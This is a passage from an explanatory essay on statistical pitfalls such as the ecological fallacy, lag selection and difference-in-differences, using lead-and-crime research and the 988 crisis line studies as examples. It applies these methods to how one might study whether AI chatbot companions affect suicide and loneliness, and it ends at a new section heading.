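The drop from 28.7% to 5.1% over a single year of lag is hard to explain as an effect of lead. People commit assaults over many years of their lives, so a real effect should fade gradually on either side of the lag with the strongest association. With only six suburbs, a few unusual years may be enough to change the result. But the researchers repeated the analysis for fraud, which is seldom impulsive, and lead never explained more than 5.5% of the variation. If their method found strong associations with everything, it should have found one for fraud. They also compared petrol lead with deaths from assault 18 years later. Lead explained about a third of the variation in New South Wales and in Victoria but only 7% in Australia as a whole, and in the sparsely populated states more lead was associated with fewer deaths.

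Nevin (2007), in *Understanding International Crime Trends*, later tested his theory on nine countries, trying lags from 5 to 45 years. For overall crime, the best lag for all nine together was 19 years. Six countries had best lags of 18 to 21 years, but West Germany and France had 14 or 15 and Australia had 26. For robbery in France, where he had only 14 years of data, the best lag was 36 years. Murder was not associated with lead in West Germany, and in Australia more lead was associated with slightly less murder.

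Nevin acknowledges that time series can match by coincidence. He replies first that no country had a significant correlation between lead and burglary at lags shorter than 10 years or longer than 38, but that still leaves almost three decades of lags in which one could appear. His better reply is that crime followed very different paths in different countries, which lead seems to track. Canada's robbery rate was five times Britain's in 1962 but less than half of it in 2002. A theory that fits such reversals deserves more credit than one that fits a single rise and fall, though nine countries with one rise and fall each are still a small sample.

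The nine-country study also shows how the estimated effect of lead can depend on which other trends are included. Nevin writes that including unemployment made no substantive difference to the estimated effect of lead on overall crime. But in his results for West Germany, it cut that estimate by more than half, from 185 to 88 crimes per 100,000 people for each microgram of lead per decilitre of blood. Unemployment was one of the few other trends he could include, and the estimate might have changed again if he had been able to include more.

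The choice of crime figures can matter as much as the choice of lag. Nevin's American data came from police records. Lauritsen and Rezey, in *When Choice of Data Matters*, compared such records from 1973 to 2012 with a national survey that asks people whether they have been victims of crime. They judge the survey more valid for serious violence up to the mid-1980s, when it showed a general decline and the police records did not. They found no association between petrol lead and serious violence in the survey data or in murder data, and conclude that the association in the police data is probably an artefact. The police may have become more thorough at recording assaults.

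### Splitting the national rate by age

A national crime rate combines people born in many years, who were exposed to different amounts of lead as children. If childhood lead exposure increases crime, people born when petrol contained the most lead should commit more crime than people born earlier or later did at the same age. Separating the generations makes the test stricter, because a change in policing or the economy affects several generations in the same year, whereas childhood lead exposure depends on when a person was born.

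McCall and Land (2004), in *Trends in environmental lead exposure and troubled youth, 1960-1995*, analysed American data in this way and found no support for Nevin's explanation. Hall points out that they had only 11 birth cohorts (groups of people born in the same period), which probably made the test weak. Eleven cohorts provide at most 11 levels of childhood exposure, so the null result is compatible with a moderate effect of lead, but harder to reconcile with an effect that explains 90% of the variation in violent crime.

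Some evidence of this kind in Nevin's later study favours lead. The arrest rate for violent crime among 16-year-olds was 29% higher than among 22-year-olds in 1994, but 12% lower in 2001. The 16-year-olds of 2001 were born in the mid-1980s, after lead in petrol had fallen steeply, and the 22-year-olds were born before most of that fall. But teenagers had also been heavily involved in the violence around the crack cocaine trade, and that violence subsided in the same years.

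### Plotting suicide or loneliness against chatbot adoption

ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so a plot of American suicide rates against chatbot adoption has four yearly points, from 2022 to 2025. Adoption rose throughout, and the suicide rate fell by 3% between 2023 and 2024. Someone could use these figures to argue that chatbots prevent suicide, but could equally use them to credit the 988 crisis line, which opened in July 2022, or anything else that has grown since then.

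Four yearly figures in random order have a 1 in 12 chance of rising every year or falling every year. If a researcher checks ten unrelated outcomes, such as suicide among men, suicide among teenagers, self-harm, loneliness and meals eaten alone, there is a 58% chance that at least one will do so, and therefore have a perfect rank correlation with steadily rising AI companion use. Real social trends are smoother than random numbers, so the true chance is higher.

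A lag would make this worse. If a researcher assumes that chatbots take two years to affect suicide, they can only compare the suicide rates for 2024 and 2025 with adoption in 2022 and 2023. A straight line fits any two points, so the fit would not be evidence of an effect. In research on lead and crime, the age of offenders at least ruled out a lag of five years. There is no comparable guide for chatbots, because nobody knows whether the main effect would come from a crisis on a single night or from years of not forming friendships.

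The time Americans spend alone was rising long before ChatGPT, so a further rise after 2022 might only continue the old trend. Researchers can extend that trend and check whether the new figures lie above it, but the result depends on which years they use to fit the trend, since including the pandemic years changes the prediction for 2025.

Monthly figures would supply 12 times as many points as annual ones but add little information about two slow trends. Comparing month-to-month changes would be more useful, because two series that merely drift in the same direction will usually have unrelated monthly changes. Researchers could check whether suicides rose or fell unusually in months when adoption jumped, for example after a company released a popular free model. This approach would have been useless for lead, since one year's exposure affects crime over a decade or more, but it suits any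 chatbot effect that appears within weeks. It requires adoption to have grown in jumps and companies to publish monthly figures.

Comparing age groups can also help. Adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support more than older adults do, so a harmful effect should raise suicide among the young relative to the old in the same year. This comparison controls for anything that affects all ages equally, but not for things that mainly affect the young, such as changes in social media or the job market for graduates.

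### How county averages can reverse the truth

Different places have different levels of adoption in the same year, so a researcher who compares many counties no longer depends on two national curves. But county averages can suggest that chatbots harm their users when users are actually doing better. Suppose that two counties have these suicide rates per 100,000 people:

| | Share using AI companions | Rate among users | Rate among others | County average |
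|---|---|---|---|---|
| County A | 20% | 8 | 10 | 9.6 |
| County B | 40% | 16 | 20 | 18.4 |

In both counties, users are a fifth less likely to die by suicide than non-users. Yet County B, which has twice as many users, has almost twice the suicide rate. Something else, perhaps more guns or fewer doctors, has doubled the risk for everyone there.

A researcher who knew only the adoption figures and the averages would see 8.8 more deaths where adoption is 20 percentage points higher. Extrapolating in a straight line gives a rate of 0.8 in a county with no users and 44.8 in a county where everyone is a user. The researcher might conclude that AI companions multiply a person's risk by 56. This mistake is the ecological fallacy, and no statistical technique can reveal it from the first and last columns alone.

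Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) gave the classic demonstration of the ecological fallacy, using data from the 1930 US census. About 10% of people born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the United States, so the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was positive, at 0.118. Across the country's nine regions, however, the correlation was −0.619, because immigrants tended to live in regions where few other people were illiterate. Someone with only the regional figures would have concluded that immigrants were more likely to be literate than people born in the United States.

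In his other example, the direction was right but the strength was not. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 for individuals, 0.773 for states and 0.946 for the nine regions. Correlations usually grow like this as areas get larger, because averaging removes most of the differences between individuals and leaves the differences between places. Robinson derived the exact relationship, which one can write as

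*correlation between areas = (r − w × √((1 − A)(1 − B))) / √(A × B)*

where *r* is the correlation among all individuals and *w* is the average correlation among individuals within the same area. *A* is the share of the variation in exposure that lies between areas rather than within them, and *B* is the same share for the outcome.

Suppose that 4% of the variation in companion use and 4% of the variation in loneliness lie between counties. If the correlation is 0.05 in the whole population and 0.02 within counties, the correlation between county averages is (0.05 − 0.02 × 0.96) / 0.04, or 0.77. A scatter plot of the counties would look convincing, even though we could predict almost nothing about a person's loneliness from whether they use a companion.

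### Hall's anomaly

Hall regards a discrepancy of this kind as the main reason to doubt that lead explains the fall in crime. Lead explained between 56% and 90% of the variation in crime in ecological studies, which compare averages for places or years, but typically less than 1% in studies that followed individual children. (The 56% figure seems to be Reyes' estimate of how far the fall in lead exposure reduced violent crime, which is not a share of variation.) In one of the individual studies, researchers measured lead in the baby teeth of about 1,000 children in Christchurch, New Zealand, and recorded their offences up to age 21. Children with more lead went on to commit more crime, but lead accounted for under 1% of the differences in their offending.

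This contrast is much weaker evidence than it seems, because the same effect can explain very different shares of the variation among people and among places. Suppose that 10% of people commit a crime, that everyone in an area has the same exposure to lead, and that each standard deviation increase in exposure adds two percentage points to the risk. Lead then creates a variance of 0.02², or 0.0004. Each person either commits a crime or does not, so the total variance among people is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. Lead therefore explains about 0.4% of the variation among people.

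Chance differences between areas of 100,000 people are tiny, with a variance of 0.09/100,000, or 0.0000009. If nothing else makes areas differ, lead explains 0.0004 of the variance out of a total of 0.0004009, or 99.8%. In areas of 1,000 people, where chance matters more, it would explain about 82%. All three figures come from the same two-point effect. Hall's range of 56–90% and his figure of under 1% could therefore both be correct, and neither measures how much crime would fall if the lead disappeared.

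Shares of variation are even less informative for suicide, because it is rare. Suppose that one standard deviation more companion use raises a county's suicide rate by a tenth, from 14.0 to 15.4 per 100,000. A rise of that size across the United States would mean almost 5,000 more deaths a year. Companion use would explain 0.00014% of the variation in suicide among individuals, but 58% among areas of a million people with no other differences. Both percentages describe the same effect, so a company and a plaintiff suing it could each truthfully quote the one that suits them.

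Researchers should compare the sizes of the effects instead. Hall describes a study that followed 250 people from poor districts of Cincinnati into their early twenties. Each additional 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of a child's blood was associated with 1.48 times as many arrests for violence. In the national health surveys that Nevin cites, the median level in young American children fell from 15.0 micrograms in the late 1970s to 3.7 around 1990. If the Cincinnati ratio held for everyone, that fall of 11.3 micrograms would divide arrests for violence by 1.48^(11.3/5), or about 2.4, which is a 59% reduction. Reyes' comparison of states, an ecological study, attributed a similar fall of 56% to lead.

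The close agreement is partly luck. The Cincinnati ratio is based on little more than 100 arrests for violence, and the children had grown up in much harsher conditions than most Americans. When researchers followed the same people to age 33, the association between average childhood lead and arrests for violence was no longer distinguishable from zero. But the calculation shows that a factor can explain a small share of the variation between individuals and still have a very large effect on the population.

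### What studies of individuals found about lead

Talayero, Robbins and colleagues (2023) reviewed the research on individuals in *The association between lead exposure and crime*, excluding ecological studies such as both of Nevin's. They found 17 papers from 13 studies. They had planned to combine the results into a single estimate, but only two studies had measured both lead and crime in the same way. Some researchers had counted arrests, while others had asked teenagers or their parents about aggressive behaviour.

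The results were mixed. Among 212 young people in Chicago, those exposed to more lead in early childhood had no more arrests than the others, though there was some sign of more antisocial behaviour. Among almost 125,000 children in Rhode Island, those exposed to more lead were more likely to end up in detention or prison. In Milwaukee, children whose blood lead had at some point reached 20 micrograms per decilitre were later 3.5 times as likely to commit gun violence as children with the lowest levels. Talayero and colleagues conclude that exposure before birth or in early childhood probably raises the risk of crime, but that the evidence is too limited to say by how much.

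Even the Milwaukee result would explain little of the variation between people. If half of all children have a 0.5% risk of committing gun violence and the other half have a 1.5% risk, the difference between the halves explains about 0.25% of the variation, even though one half's risk is three times the other's.

Imprecise measurement also makes studies of individuals understate lead's effect. Talayero and colleagues note that half of the lead in a person's blood is gone after about 36 days, so a single blood test mostly reflects exposure over the last month or two. Ecological studies average over thousands of children, which largely removes this kind of random error.

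### One hundred census tracts in St Louis

A comparison of very small areas can still have a small sample, even when it uses many individual records. Researchers in St Louis combined almost 60,000 blood tests from young children with about 90,000 crimes and found more crime in the census tracts where more children had high lead levels. The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in the blog post *Can a census-tract-level regression analysis untangle correlation between lead and crime?* that the real sample was about 100, the number of census tracts. More blood tests make each tract's average more accurate without adding tracts.

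Lead and poverty were also highly correlated across those tracts. To separate their effects, researchers need poor tracts with little lead and prosperous tracts with a lot of it, and a sample of 100 may include few of either. At Gelman's request, one of the researchers ran a simpler analysis and plotted the tracts in three groups by level of disadvantage. In each group, tracts with more lead tended to have more crime, most clearly in the least disadvantaged group. Gelman concluded that the correlation "seems real" but warned against overinterpreting it, because the data are observational. One of his readers added that three groups are too coarse, because the poorer tracts within each group probably still have more lead, so poverty alone could produce the pattern.

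Another reader noticed that the children tested for lead cannot have committed most of the crimes. The blood tests came from children under six between 1996 and 2007, and the crimes took place between 2008 and 2010, when the average tested child was about ten. The study's defenders could answer that the tracts with the most lead in 2000 probably also had the most in 1985, when many of the offenders were small. But those tracts were probably also the poorest in 1985, so this answer makes it harder to separate the effects of lead from those of long-term poverty.

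In a follow-up, Boutwell, Nelson and colleagues (2017) adjusted for sociological differences between tracts and found that higher lead levels were associated with about 3% more gun crime, assault, robbery and murder. The four ratios are nearly identical, which could mean that lead affects all violent crime equally, but a general difference between neighbourhoods would produce the same result.

### Effects that individual comparisons miss

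In the example of the two counties, guns or a lack of doctors doubled the suicide rate in County B, but the same numbers would fit a more worrying explanation. Perhaps so many people in County B talk to chatbots that clubs have closed and friends have stopped phoning. This harms everyone, though users have the chatbot for comfort. Researchers who studied individuals would find that users do better than their neighbours and might recommend that more people use AI companions, whereas the county averages would correctly suggest that the companions do harm.

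A model with separate terms for the person and the place can describe both effects:

*a person's risk = baseline + b (if the person uses a companion) + c × share of the county using companions*

Suppose that *b* is −2 per 100,000 and *c* is +5. In every county, users have a lower risk than non-users. But if adoption rises from zero to 40%, the benefit to users lowers the county's rate by 0.8 and the spillover raises it by 2.0, so the rate rises by 1.2. Comparing users with non-users in the same county can estimate only *b*, because the spillover affects both groups equally.

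Lead could have worked in a similar way. A boy made impulsive by lead may draw his friends into fights, or provoke retaliation from people with little lead in their blood. Offences by less exposed people add to the city's crime rate, but in a study of individuals they narrow the difference between the more and less exposed, which makes the effect of lead look smaller. An ecological study can therefore find a larger effect than an individual study even when no fallacy is involved.

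Robinson's census data also show how much place can matter. In the four regions for which he printed full figures, all outside the South, about 4% of Black people were illiterate. In the rest of the country, which included the South and its segregated schools, the figure was about 19%. A single individual correlation of 0.203 does not reflect that difference. A team at the Harvard School of Public Health has reanalysed Robinson's data. According to Harvard Medical School, the team accepts his calculations but thinks researchers have since put too much emphasis on individual-level data.

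An association between county averages is still not trustworthy in itself, because the term *c* captures spillovers along with gun ownership, the availability of doctors, unemployment and everything else that differs between counties with many users and counties with few.

### What a comparison of counties or countries would need

Such a comparison would first need enough places with independent measurements. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, but neighbouring counties resemble each other, and Microsoft's method makes its estimates for them even more alike. In Microsoft's test, age and urban character accounted for about 77% of the variation in estimated AI use (the correlation of 0.88, squared). After adjusting for both, a researcher would have less than a quarter of the variation left, and some of that is error. A survey that asked a few hundred people in each of 200 counties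 about using AI for companionship might be more useful than estimates for all 3,000.

Stretesky and Lynch's *The relationship between lead and crime* is a useful model for the adjustments. They compared air lead with crime in 2,772 American counties and found more property crime and violent crime where there was more lead. They adjusted for general air pollution as well as social conditions. Factories that emit lead usually emit other pollutants too, and the areas around them tend to be poor. If lead still predicts crime among counties with equally polluted air, poverty near factories is a less likely explanation. A study of AI companions could adjust in the same way for the use of AI at work. Counties where many people use chatbots for work but few use them for company would be especially informative, as would counties with the reverse pattern.

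The researcher would also need data on individuals within each county. Someone who knew the suicide rates of users and non-users in both counties would not have concluded that companions multiply the risk by 56. Surveys could provide such data for loneliness, and linked health records, where they exist, could provide it for suicide.

Countries may differ more in their use of AI companions than counties do, so comparing countries would make large spillovers easier to see. But only a few dozen countries have reliable yearly death statistics, and they differ in religion, alcohol consumption, access to guns and how coroners classify deaths. With 40 countries and ten plausible confounders, a researcher could get many different answers by choosing which confounders to include. Researchers should therefore fix and publish the lag, age groups and adjustments before anyone looks at the death data,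 which Nevin did not do with his lags.

The dates in the St Louis study suggest one more test. Before looking at recent deaths, the researcher can check whether a county's companion use in 2026 "predicts" its suicide rate between 2015 and 2019, which ChatGPT cannot have affected. If counties with high use had 15% fewer suicides than others in both 2019 and 2026, the comparison gives no reason to think that chatbots prevent suicide. If the difference grew from 15% to 20%, the additional five points still need an explanation.

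## Using the uneven arrival of a technology

Most counties with many guns in 2026 also had many in 2021, so difference-in-differences removes most of the bias from gun ownership. The method is most convincing when a technology reached some places earlier or more strongly than others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. A study that uses such differences is called a rollout timing design.

### The difference-in-differences equation

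With many places and years, researchers estimate

*outcome in place p and year t = place effect + year effect + β × exposure in place p and year t + error*

The place effect covers everything about a place that stays constant during the study, such as a long-standing shortage of psychiatrists. The year effect covers whatever changes by the same amount everywhere, such as a national recession. Exposure can be zero where the technology is absent and one where it is present, or it can be a quantity such as the share of adults who use companions. β is the change in the outcome when exposure rises by one, and the error is everything left over. Researchers often add measured characteristics that change over time, such as unemployment.

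Imagine that an AI companion launches in the north of a country in 2025 but not in the south, and that hospitals record these self-harm visits per 100,000 people:

| | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | 47 | +7 |
| South | 60 | 64 | +4 |

The place effects are 40 and 60. The south had no companion, so its rise of 4 is the year effect. The north's rise of 7 is the same 4 plus β, so β is 3. This estimate is right only if trends were parallel, meaning that visits in the north would also have risen by 4 without the companion. If a crisis clinic closed there in 2025 and the closure added 2 visits, the companion's true effect was 1.

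Whether trends are parallel also depends on whether change is measured in numbers or percentages. Visits in the south rose by 6.7%. If visits in the north would have risen by the same percentage without the companion, they would have reached 42.7, and the companion's effect was 4.3 instead of 3. When two places start at different levels, their trends cannot be parallel in both numbers and percentages unless nothing changes, so the researcher has to justify using one or the other.

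The estimate comes only from differences between places. If the companion had reached the north and south on the same day and become equally popular in both, the year effect would have absorbed its entire effect, however large. The year effect also absorbs any spillover that reaches all places equally, for example through online friendships.

### Lead in American petrol

Lead in petrol suits this method because states did not choose how fast to phase it out. The federal government set limits for refiners, and the amount of lead in a state's petrol then depended on which pipelines supplied the state, how old its cars were and which grades its drivers bought. In 1975, a gallon of regular leaded petrol contained 1.85 grams of lead in Nebraska and 2.30 in Mississippi, according to Reyes.

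Reyes first compared the third of states where lead fell most in the 1970s with the third where it fell least. Between 1985 and 2002, violent crime fell by 26.8% in the first group and rose by 0.9% in the second. The groups showed no consistent difference before 1990, when few people born after the cuts had reached 17, as one would expect if lead was the cause. But property crime also fell about 20 percentage points more in the first group. In a fuller analysis, Reyes found almost no effect of lead on property crime, so something else probably changed in those states too.

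For the fuller analysis, Reyes calculated the childhood lead exposure of the people likely to be committing crimes in each state and year. The figure for 1995 is an average of the lead in petrol when that year's 18-year-olds, 25-year-olds and other age groups were small, weighted by each age's share of national arrests in 1985. This fixes the delay between exposure and crime in advance, whereas Nevin had picked the delay that fitted best. Reyes also used census data to correct for migration, since typically more than a quarter of people had left their birth state by age 22.

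The regression covers 50 states and Washington DC over 18 years. It includes state and year effects and adjusts for unemployment, income, police, prisoners, abortion and several other factors. The outcome is the logarithm of the crime rate, so Reyes assumes parallel trends in percentage terms. The estimated elasticity of violent crime with respect to childhood lead is 0.785, so 10% less lead goes with about 8% less violent crime. The standard error is 0.403, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 1.6.

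Reyes concludes from this elasticity that the fall in lead reduced violent crime by 56% between 1992 and 2002. That figure looks too high even if the elasticity is right. Average exposure in the study fell from 1.58 to 0.80 grams per gallon between 1990 and 2000, which would imply a 38% fall in violent crime. Moving the period by two years would not explain the difference, because a 56% fall would require exposure to drop by about 1.3 grams per gallon.

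Violent crime actually fell by 34%. Reyes attributes a further 29% reduction to legal abortion and about 23% to police, prisons and other factors. Together with the 56% for lead, these would have cut violent crime by about three quarters. Reyes acknowledges that their combined effect is larger than the actual decline and that unknown factors must have pushed crime up. Those factors would have had to multiply violent crime by about 2.7, so it seems more likely that at least one of the estimates is too large.

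The result also depends on how one models other changes over time. When Reyes lets each state follow its own straight-line trend, the elasticity drops to 0.24, with a standard error of 0.75. When she allows separate year effects for each region, it rises to 1.81. Reyes points out that state trends remove much of the useful variation in lead, as they would for any exposure that changes smoothly. The estimate with state trends is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or the original result. But state trends would be the right adjustment if states with large falls in lead were already on a different path for other reasons, and we cannot tell from the data whether they were.

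The estimate for murder depends on which states are included. The elasticity is 0.37 (standard error 0.60) for all states and 1.08 (standard error 0.39) without New York, California and Washington DC. New York and Washington DC account for nearly all of the difference. Reyes suggests that crack cocaine, gangs and guns drove murder there. She also has a reason for leaving out these places that does not depend on the crime results, since petrol lead predicts children's blood lead better without them. Even so, the finding is weak evidence about murder because it appears only when the places with the best-known murder epidemics are removed.

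California shows how parallel trends can fail. The state removed lead ahead of the federal schedule and legalised abortion early, and crack cocaine rose and fell early in Los Angeles (Aizer and Currie, 2017, *Lead and Juvenile Delinquency*). A state effect cannot separate these changes because they all happened during the years being studied.

### Sweden, Rhode Island and lead water pipes

Later researchers looked for comparisons within much smaller areas. Grönqvist, Nilsson and Robling (2017), in *Early lead exposure and outcomes in adulthood*, followed about 800,000 Swedish children born between 1972 and 1984. Sweden cut the maximum lead in petrol by 80% between 1973 and 1981, and lead fell more in neighbourhoods that had started with more of it. The researchers measured local lead using moss the government had collected across the country. Moss has no roots, so the lead in it comes from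 the air. Their equation includes neighbourhood and birth-year effects, which let them test whether children's later lives improved more, relative to older children from the same neighbourhood, in places where lead fell more.

They found that an additional 10 milligrams of lead per kilogram of moss raised the chance of a criminal conviction by age 24 by 0.18 percentage points, from an average of 16.4%. The estimate hardly changed when they adjusted for family background, local employment and other metals from traffic. With all adjustments, the estimate for violent crime was 0.02 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

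Below a threshold of roughly 3 to 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, additional lead made much less difference. After a particularly large cut in 1980 and 1981, outcomes improved in neighbourhoods above the threshold but not in those below it. This is a useful test because the effects of a national change in schools or policing would have been unlikely to stop at the same threshold. An earlier version of the study, *Childhood Lead Exposure and Criminal Behavior* (2014), estimated that the phase-out reduced crime by 7% to 14%. This is far below Reyes' 56%, but Swedish children had less lead in their blood to begin with, and the Swedish figure is not limited to violent crime.

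Aizer and Currie studied the effects of lead that cars had left in Rhode Island's soil. Exhaust lead mostly fell within 50 metres of a road, so children born in the early 1990s had more lead in their blood if they lived beside a busy road. The soil gradually became cleaner, and for children born in 2004 the difference had almost disappeared. Aizer and Currie linked blood tests, school records and detention records for 120,000 children and compared the changes near busy roads with the changes elsewhere in the same neighbourhoods.

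They used closeness to a busy road, combined with year of birth, as an instrument, which is something that changes exposure but has no other route to the outcome. The basic calculation is

*effect of exposure = difference in the change in outcome / difference in the change in exposure*

If blood lead fell by four units and the school suspension rate by 2.0 percentage points near busy roads, compared with three units and 1.5 points elsewhere, each unit of lead would raise the suspension rate by 0.5 points. Using group averages also removes most of the random error in individual blood tests.

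Aizer and Currie estimate that each additional microgram of lead per decilitre of blood raised the probability of suspension by 6.4% to 9.3%. Among boys it raised the probability of detention by 27% to 74%, a wide range because few children were detained. Ordinary comparisons of the same children give considerably smaller effects. Poverty exaggerates the effect in those comparisons, since poor children have more lead and more trouble at school, but measurement error apparently hid more of it than poverty added. The main worry is that living near a busy road became healthier in other ways too. It is somewhat reassuring that birth weight, which responds to air pollution, did not improve more near those roads.

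In *Lead exposure and violent crime in the early twentieth century*, Feigenbaum and Muller (2016) could not compare changes over time, because they knew which of 545 American cities had lead water pipes in 1897 but had reliable homicide figures only for 1921 to 1936. They relied instead on distance by rail from a lead refinery, which affected the price of lead pipes, and on the acidity of the water. The acidity comparison is a difference-in-differences with acidity in place of time. Acidic water dissolves more lead, so acidity should matter more in cities with lead pipes. As Brookings explains, cities with lead pipes but less acidic water, and cities with acidic water but other pipes, both serve as comparisons.

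Cities with lead pipes had homicide rates 14% to 36% higher than cities without them, depending on the method, according to Mother Jones (2016). Feigenbaum and Muller also checked other causes of death. Cities with lead pipes had no more deaths from typhoid or tuberculosis, though they would be expected to have more if they were simply poorer. They did have more deaths from influenza and scarlet fever, which nobody had linked to lead.

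Each of these studies could be wrong, but they would have to be wrong for different reasons. The cities with lead pipes in the 1890s were not the ones that later received the most lead from petrol, and the history of crack cocaine in Los Angeles cannot explain convictions in Sweden. Together, the studies make a stronger case that lead increases crime than any one of them alone, though the size of the effect remains uncertain.

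### Broadband in Italy and Facebook in American colleges

By the end of 2000, only 117 of Italy's 8,100 municipalities had broadband, and by the end of 2005 about half did. Towns close to a major telephone exchange tended to get it sooner because they needed less new cable. Engineers had chosen the sites of these exchanges long before the internet, when a town's distance from one made little difference to residents. *Lost in the Net?* (Donati, Durante and colleagues, 2022) used this distance to predict when each town got broadband, and compared those predictions with psychiatric diagnoses from every hospital in Italy.

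They found no significant effect in the whole sample of people born between 1974 and 1995. But among those born from 1985 onwards, broadband increased diagnoses of depression, anxiety, drug abuse and personality disorders. Columbia Business School, where Donati works, reports that these younger people were over 20% more likely to be hospitalised for a mental health problem in a given year in towns with full access than in towns with none. People born earlier showed no meaningful change.

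The older group makes the result more credible, because if towns near an exchange had gained a new psychiatric ward, admissions should have risen among 30-year-olds too. Self-harm and compulsory admissions also increased, which is hard to attribute to families reading about depression online. Donati and colleagues report that ten percentage points more broadband access raised the probability of "a case" of depression or anxiety among young men by 3.7 points. They built their data by town and year, so this is probably the probability that a town recorded any case. It cannot be an individual's risk of going to hospital, because full access would then raise that risk by 37 points.

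Because the study covers whole towns, its estimates also include spillovers onto people who never went online but whose friends did.

Facebook spread in a similar way. It opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then at one college after another before admitting the general public in September 2006. Students needed an email address from a college where Facebook had opened, so their access depended on Facebook's decisions rather than their own mood. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) compared the change in students' answers to health surveys after Facebook reached their college with changes at colleges it reached at other times. Poor mental health increased by about 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook opened at more selective colleges first, but this would bias the result only if students' mental health was already changing differently there.

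### When places start at different times

The standard regression can give a badly wrong estimate when places get the technology at different times and its effect grows over time. In this example, the technology reaches one town in year 2 and the other in year 3. It raises the outcome by 1 in its first year in a town and by 3 in its second. Without it, the outcome would have stayed at 10 in both towns.

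| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early town | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Late town | 10 | 10 | 11 |

From year 1 to year 2, the outcome rises by 1 in the early town and not at all in the late one, which correctly gives an effect of 1. From year 2 to year 3, the late town gets the technology and its outcome rises by 1. But the regression uses the early town as the comparison, where the outcome rises by 2 because the effect is still growing, so the second comparison gives an effect of −1. The regression averages the two comparisons, and the estimate is zero even though the technology raised the outcome in every town and year it reached. If the outcome in the early town had risen to 14, the estimate would have been −0.5 and the technology would have seemed beneficial.

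Goodman-Bacon (2021) showed that the usual estimate is a weighted average of all such comparisons, including those that use already exposed places as the comparison group. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2021) proposed an alternative that compares newly exposed places only with places the technology has not yet reached. It estimates a separate effect for each starting date and each later year, then averages them. In the example, it would use only the first comparison and estimate an effect of 1. It could not estimate the effect of 3, because by year 3 no unexposed town is left.

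The effect of companions quite likely builds up over time. If people lose touch with friends over several years, early adopters will still be getting lonelier when later adopters begin, and the standard regression could make companions look harmless or even helpful.

### ChatGPT arrived almost everywhere at once

Within days of ChatGPT's release, anyone with an internet connection in most countries could use it, so researchers have no equivalent of the Italian towns that did not yet have a cable. The newer estimators don't solve this problem, because they also need places that the technology has not reached.

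Researchers can still ask whether suicide rates changed more where more people took up chatbots. This also requires assuming that an additional user has the same average effect in places with high and low uptake. Suppose 10% of people in one state use companions, mostly casually, and each percentage point of use adds 0.05 suicides per 100,000 people. In another state only 4% use them, but these users are more isolated, and each point adds 0.15. The suicide rate rises by 0.5 per 100,000 in the first state and 0.6 in the second. A difference-in-differences comparison would show a smaller rise where more people used companions, wrongly suggesting that companions prevent suicide.

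Uptake also depends on education, age and work, as Microsoft's county estimates show. Place effects remove permanent differences between a college town and a mining county, but not changes after 2022 that affected one more than the other, such as rising interest rates, layoffs at technology companies or the decline in overdose deaths. If suicide in high-uptake counties was already falling by 0.1 per 100,000 a year relative to other counties, three years of that trend would look like a reduction of 0.3 per 100,000 due to chatbots.

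Plotting perhaps ten years of earlier data could reveal such a trend, though suicide rates are noisy enough to hide a small one. Comparing young people with older people in the same county, as in the Italian study, would also remove anything that affected the whole county equally.

### Two studies of the 988 crisis line

The 988 crisis line had the same problem. In July 2022, the United States replaced its ten-digit suicide hotline number with 988 everywhere at once and added more than $1.5 billion in funding. Two research groups then used different kinds of variation between states and reached conflicting conclusions.

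Patel, Liu and Jena (2026) used earlier trends to forecast how many people aged 15 to 34 would die by suicide between July 2022 and December 2024. According to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026), they forecast 39,901 deaths, and 35,529 occurred, 11% fewer. Deaths were 18.2% below the forecast in the ten states where the number of answered 988 calls grew most (by 146%), and 10.6% below it in the ten where the number grew least (by 24%). Patel and colleagues suggest that greater use of the lifeline may have led to larger reductions.

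Comparing the two groups of states suggests a smaller role for the line. Answered calls grew by about 123 percentage points more in the first group, and deaths fell by 7.6 points more. Linear extrapolation from the two groups implies that a state with no growth in calls would still have had about 9% fewer deaths than forecast. Either most of the shortfall had other causes, or the forecast was too high. Suicides among people aged 65 and over, who use the line less, were also 4.5% below forecast.

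Growth in calls to the 988 hotline also depends partly on states' choices. States where more people call may be investing more in suicide prevention generally, as Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a researcher at Syracuse University, says in Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*. In her survey of adults under 50, far more people named generative AI than 988 as a possible source of support.

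ChatGPT was available for 25 of the 30 months that Patel and colleagues studied. Someone could therefore use much of the same evidence to argue that chatbots reduced suicide, since suicide fell most among young adults, who use chatbots most, and less among older people. The strongest objection is that Patel and colleagues found no similar fall among young people in England, where ChatGPT was equally available. Inquests delay the registration of English suicides, which makes this comparison less decisive. But without it, researchers could hardly use the American figures to separate the effect of a crisis line from that of a chatbot released four and a half months later.

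Hansen, Kannan and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health*, compared states by how many calls they had failed to answer locally before 988, rather than by growth in calls. They expected the new money to make the most difference where this gap was largest. Those states did go on to answer more calls and a larger share of them, but suicide did not detectably fall there relative to other states. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even modest short-run reductions.

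This design is better for testing whether more local capacity prevents suicide, because a state's capacity gap before July 2022 cannot result from prevention campaigns it ran afterwards. Capacity gaps are still not random, since a state that neglected its call centres may have neglected other services, but the place effect removes the part of that neglect that stayed constant.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. When a local centre could not answer, the call usually went to a national backup centre, so many callers in states with large gaps reached someone anyway. Hansen and colleagues therefore estimate the benefit of additional local capacity. If having a memorable crisis number saved lives equally in every state, their year effects would have absorbed that benefit. Patel and colleagues could detect it with their forecast, but could not separate it from the effects of anything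 else that changed in 2022. Neither study can establish how many deaths 988 prevented nationally, and studies of ChatGPT will have the same difficulty.

Researchers studying chatbots should look for a factor that was in place before November 2022 and predicts where companion use later grew, instead of using the growth itself. They would first have to show that the factor did predict companion use, as Hansen and colleagues showed that theirs predicted answered calls.

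### Possible sources of variation in chatbot use

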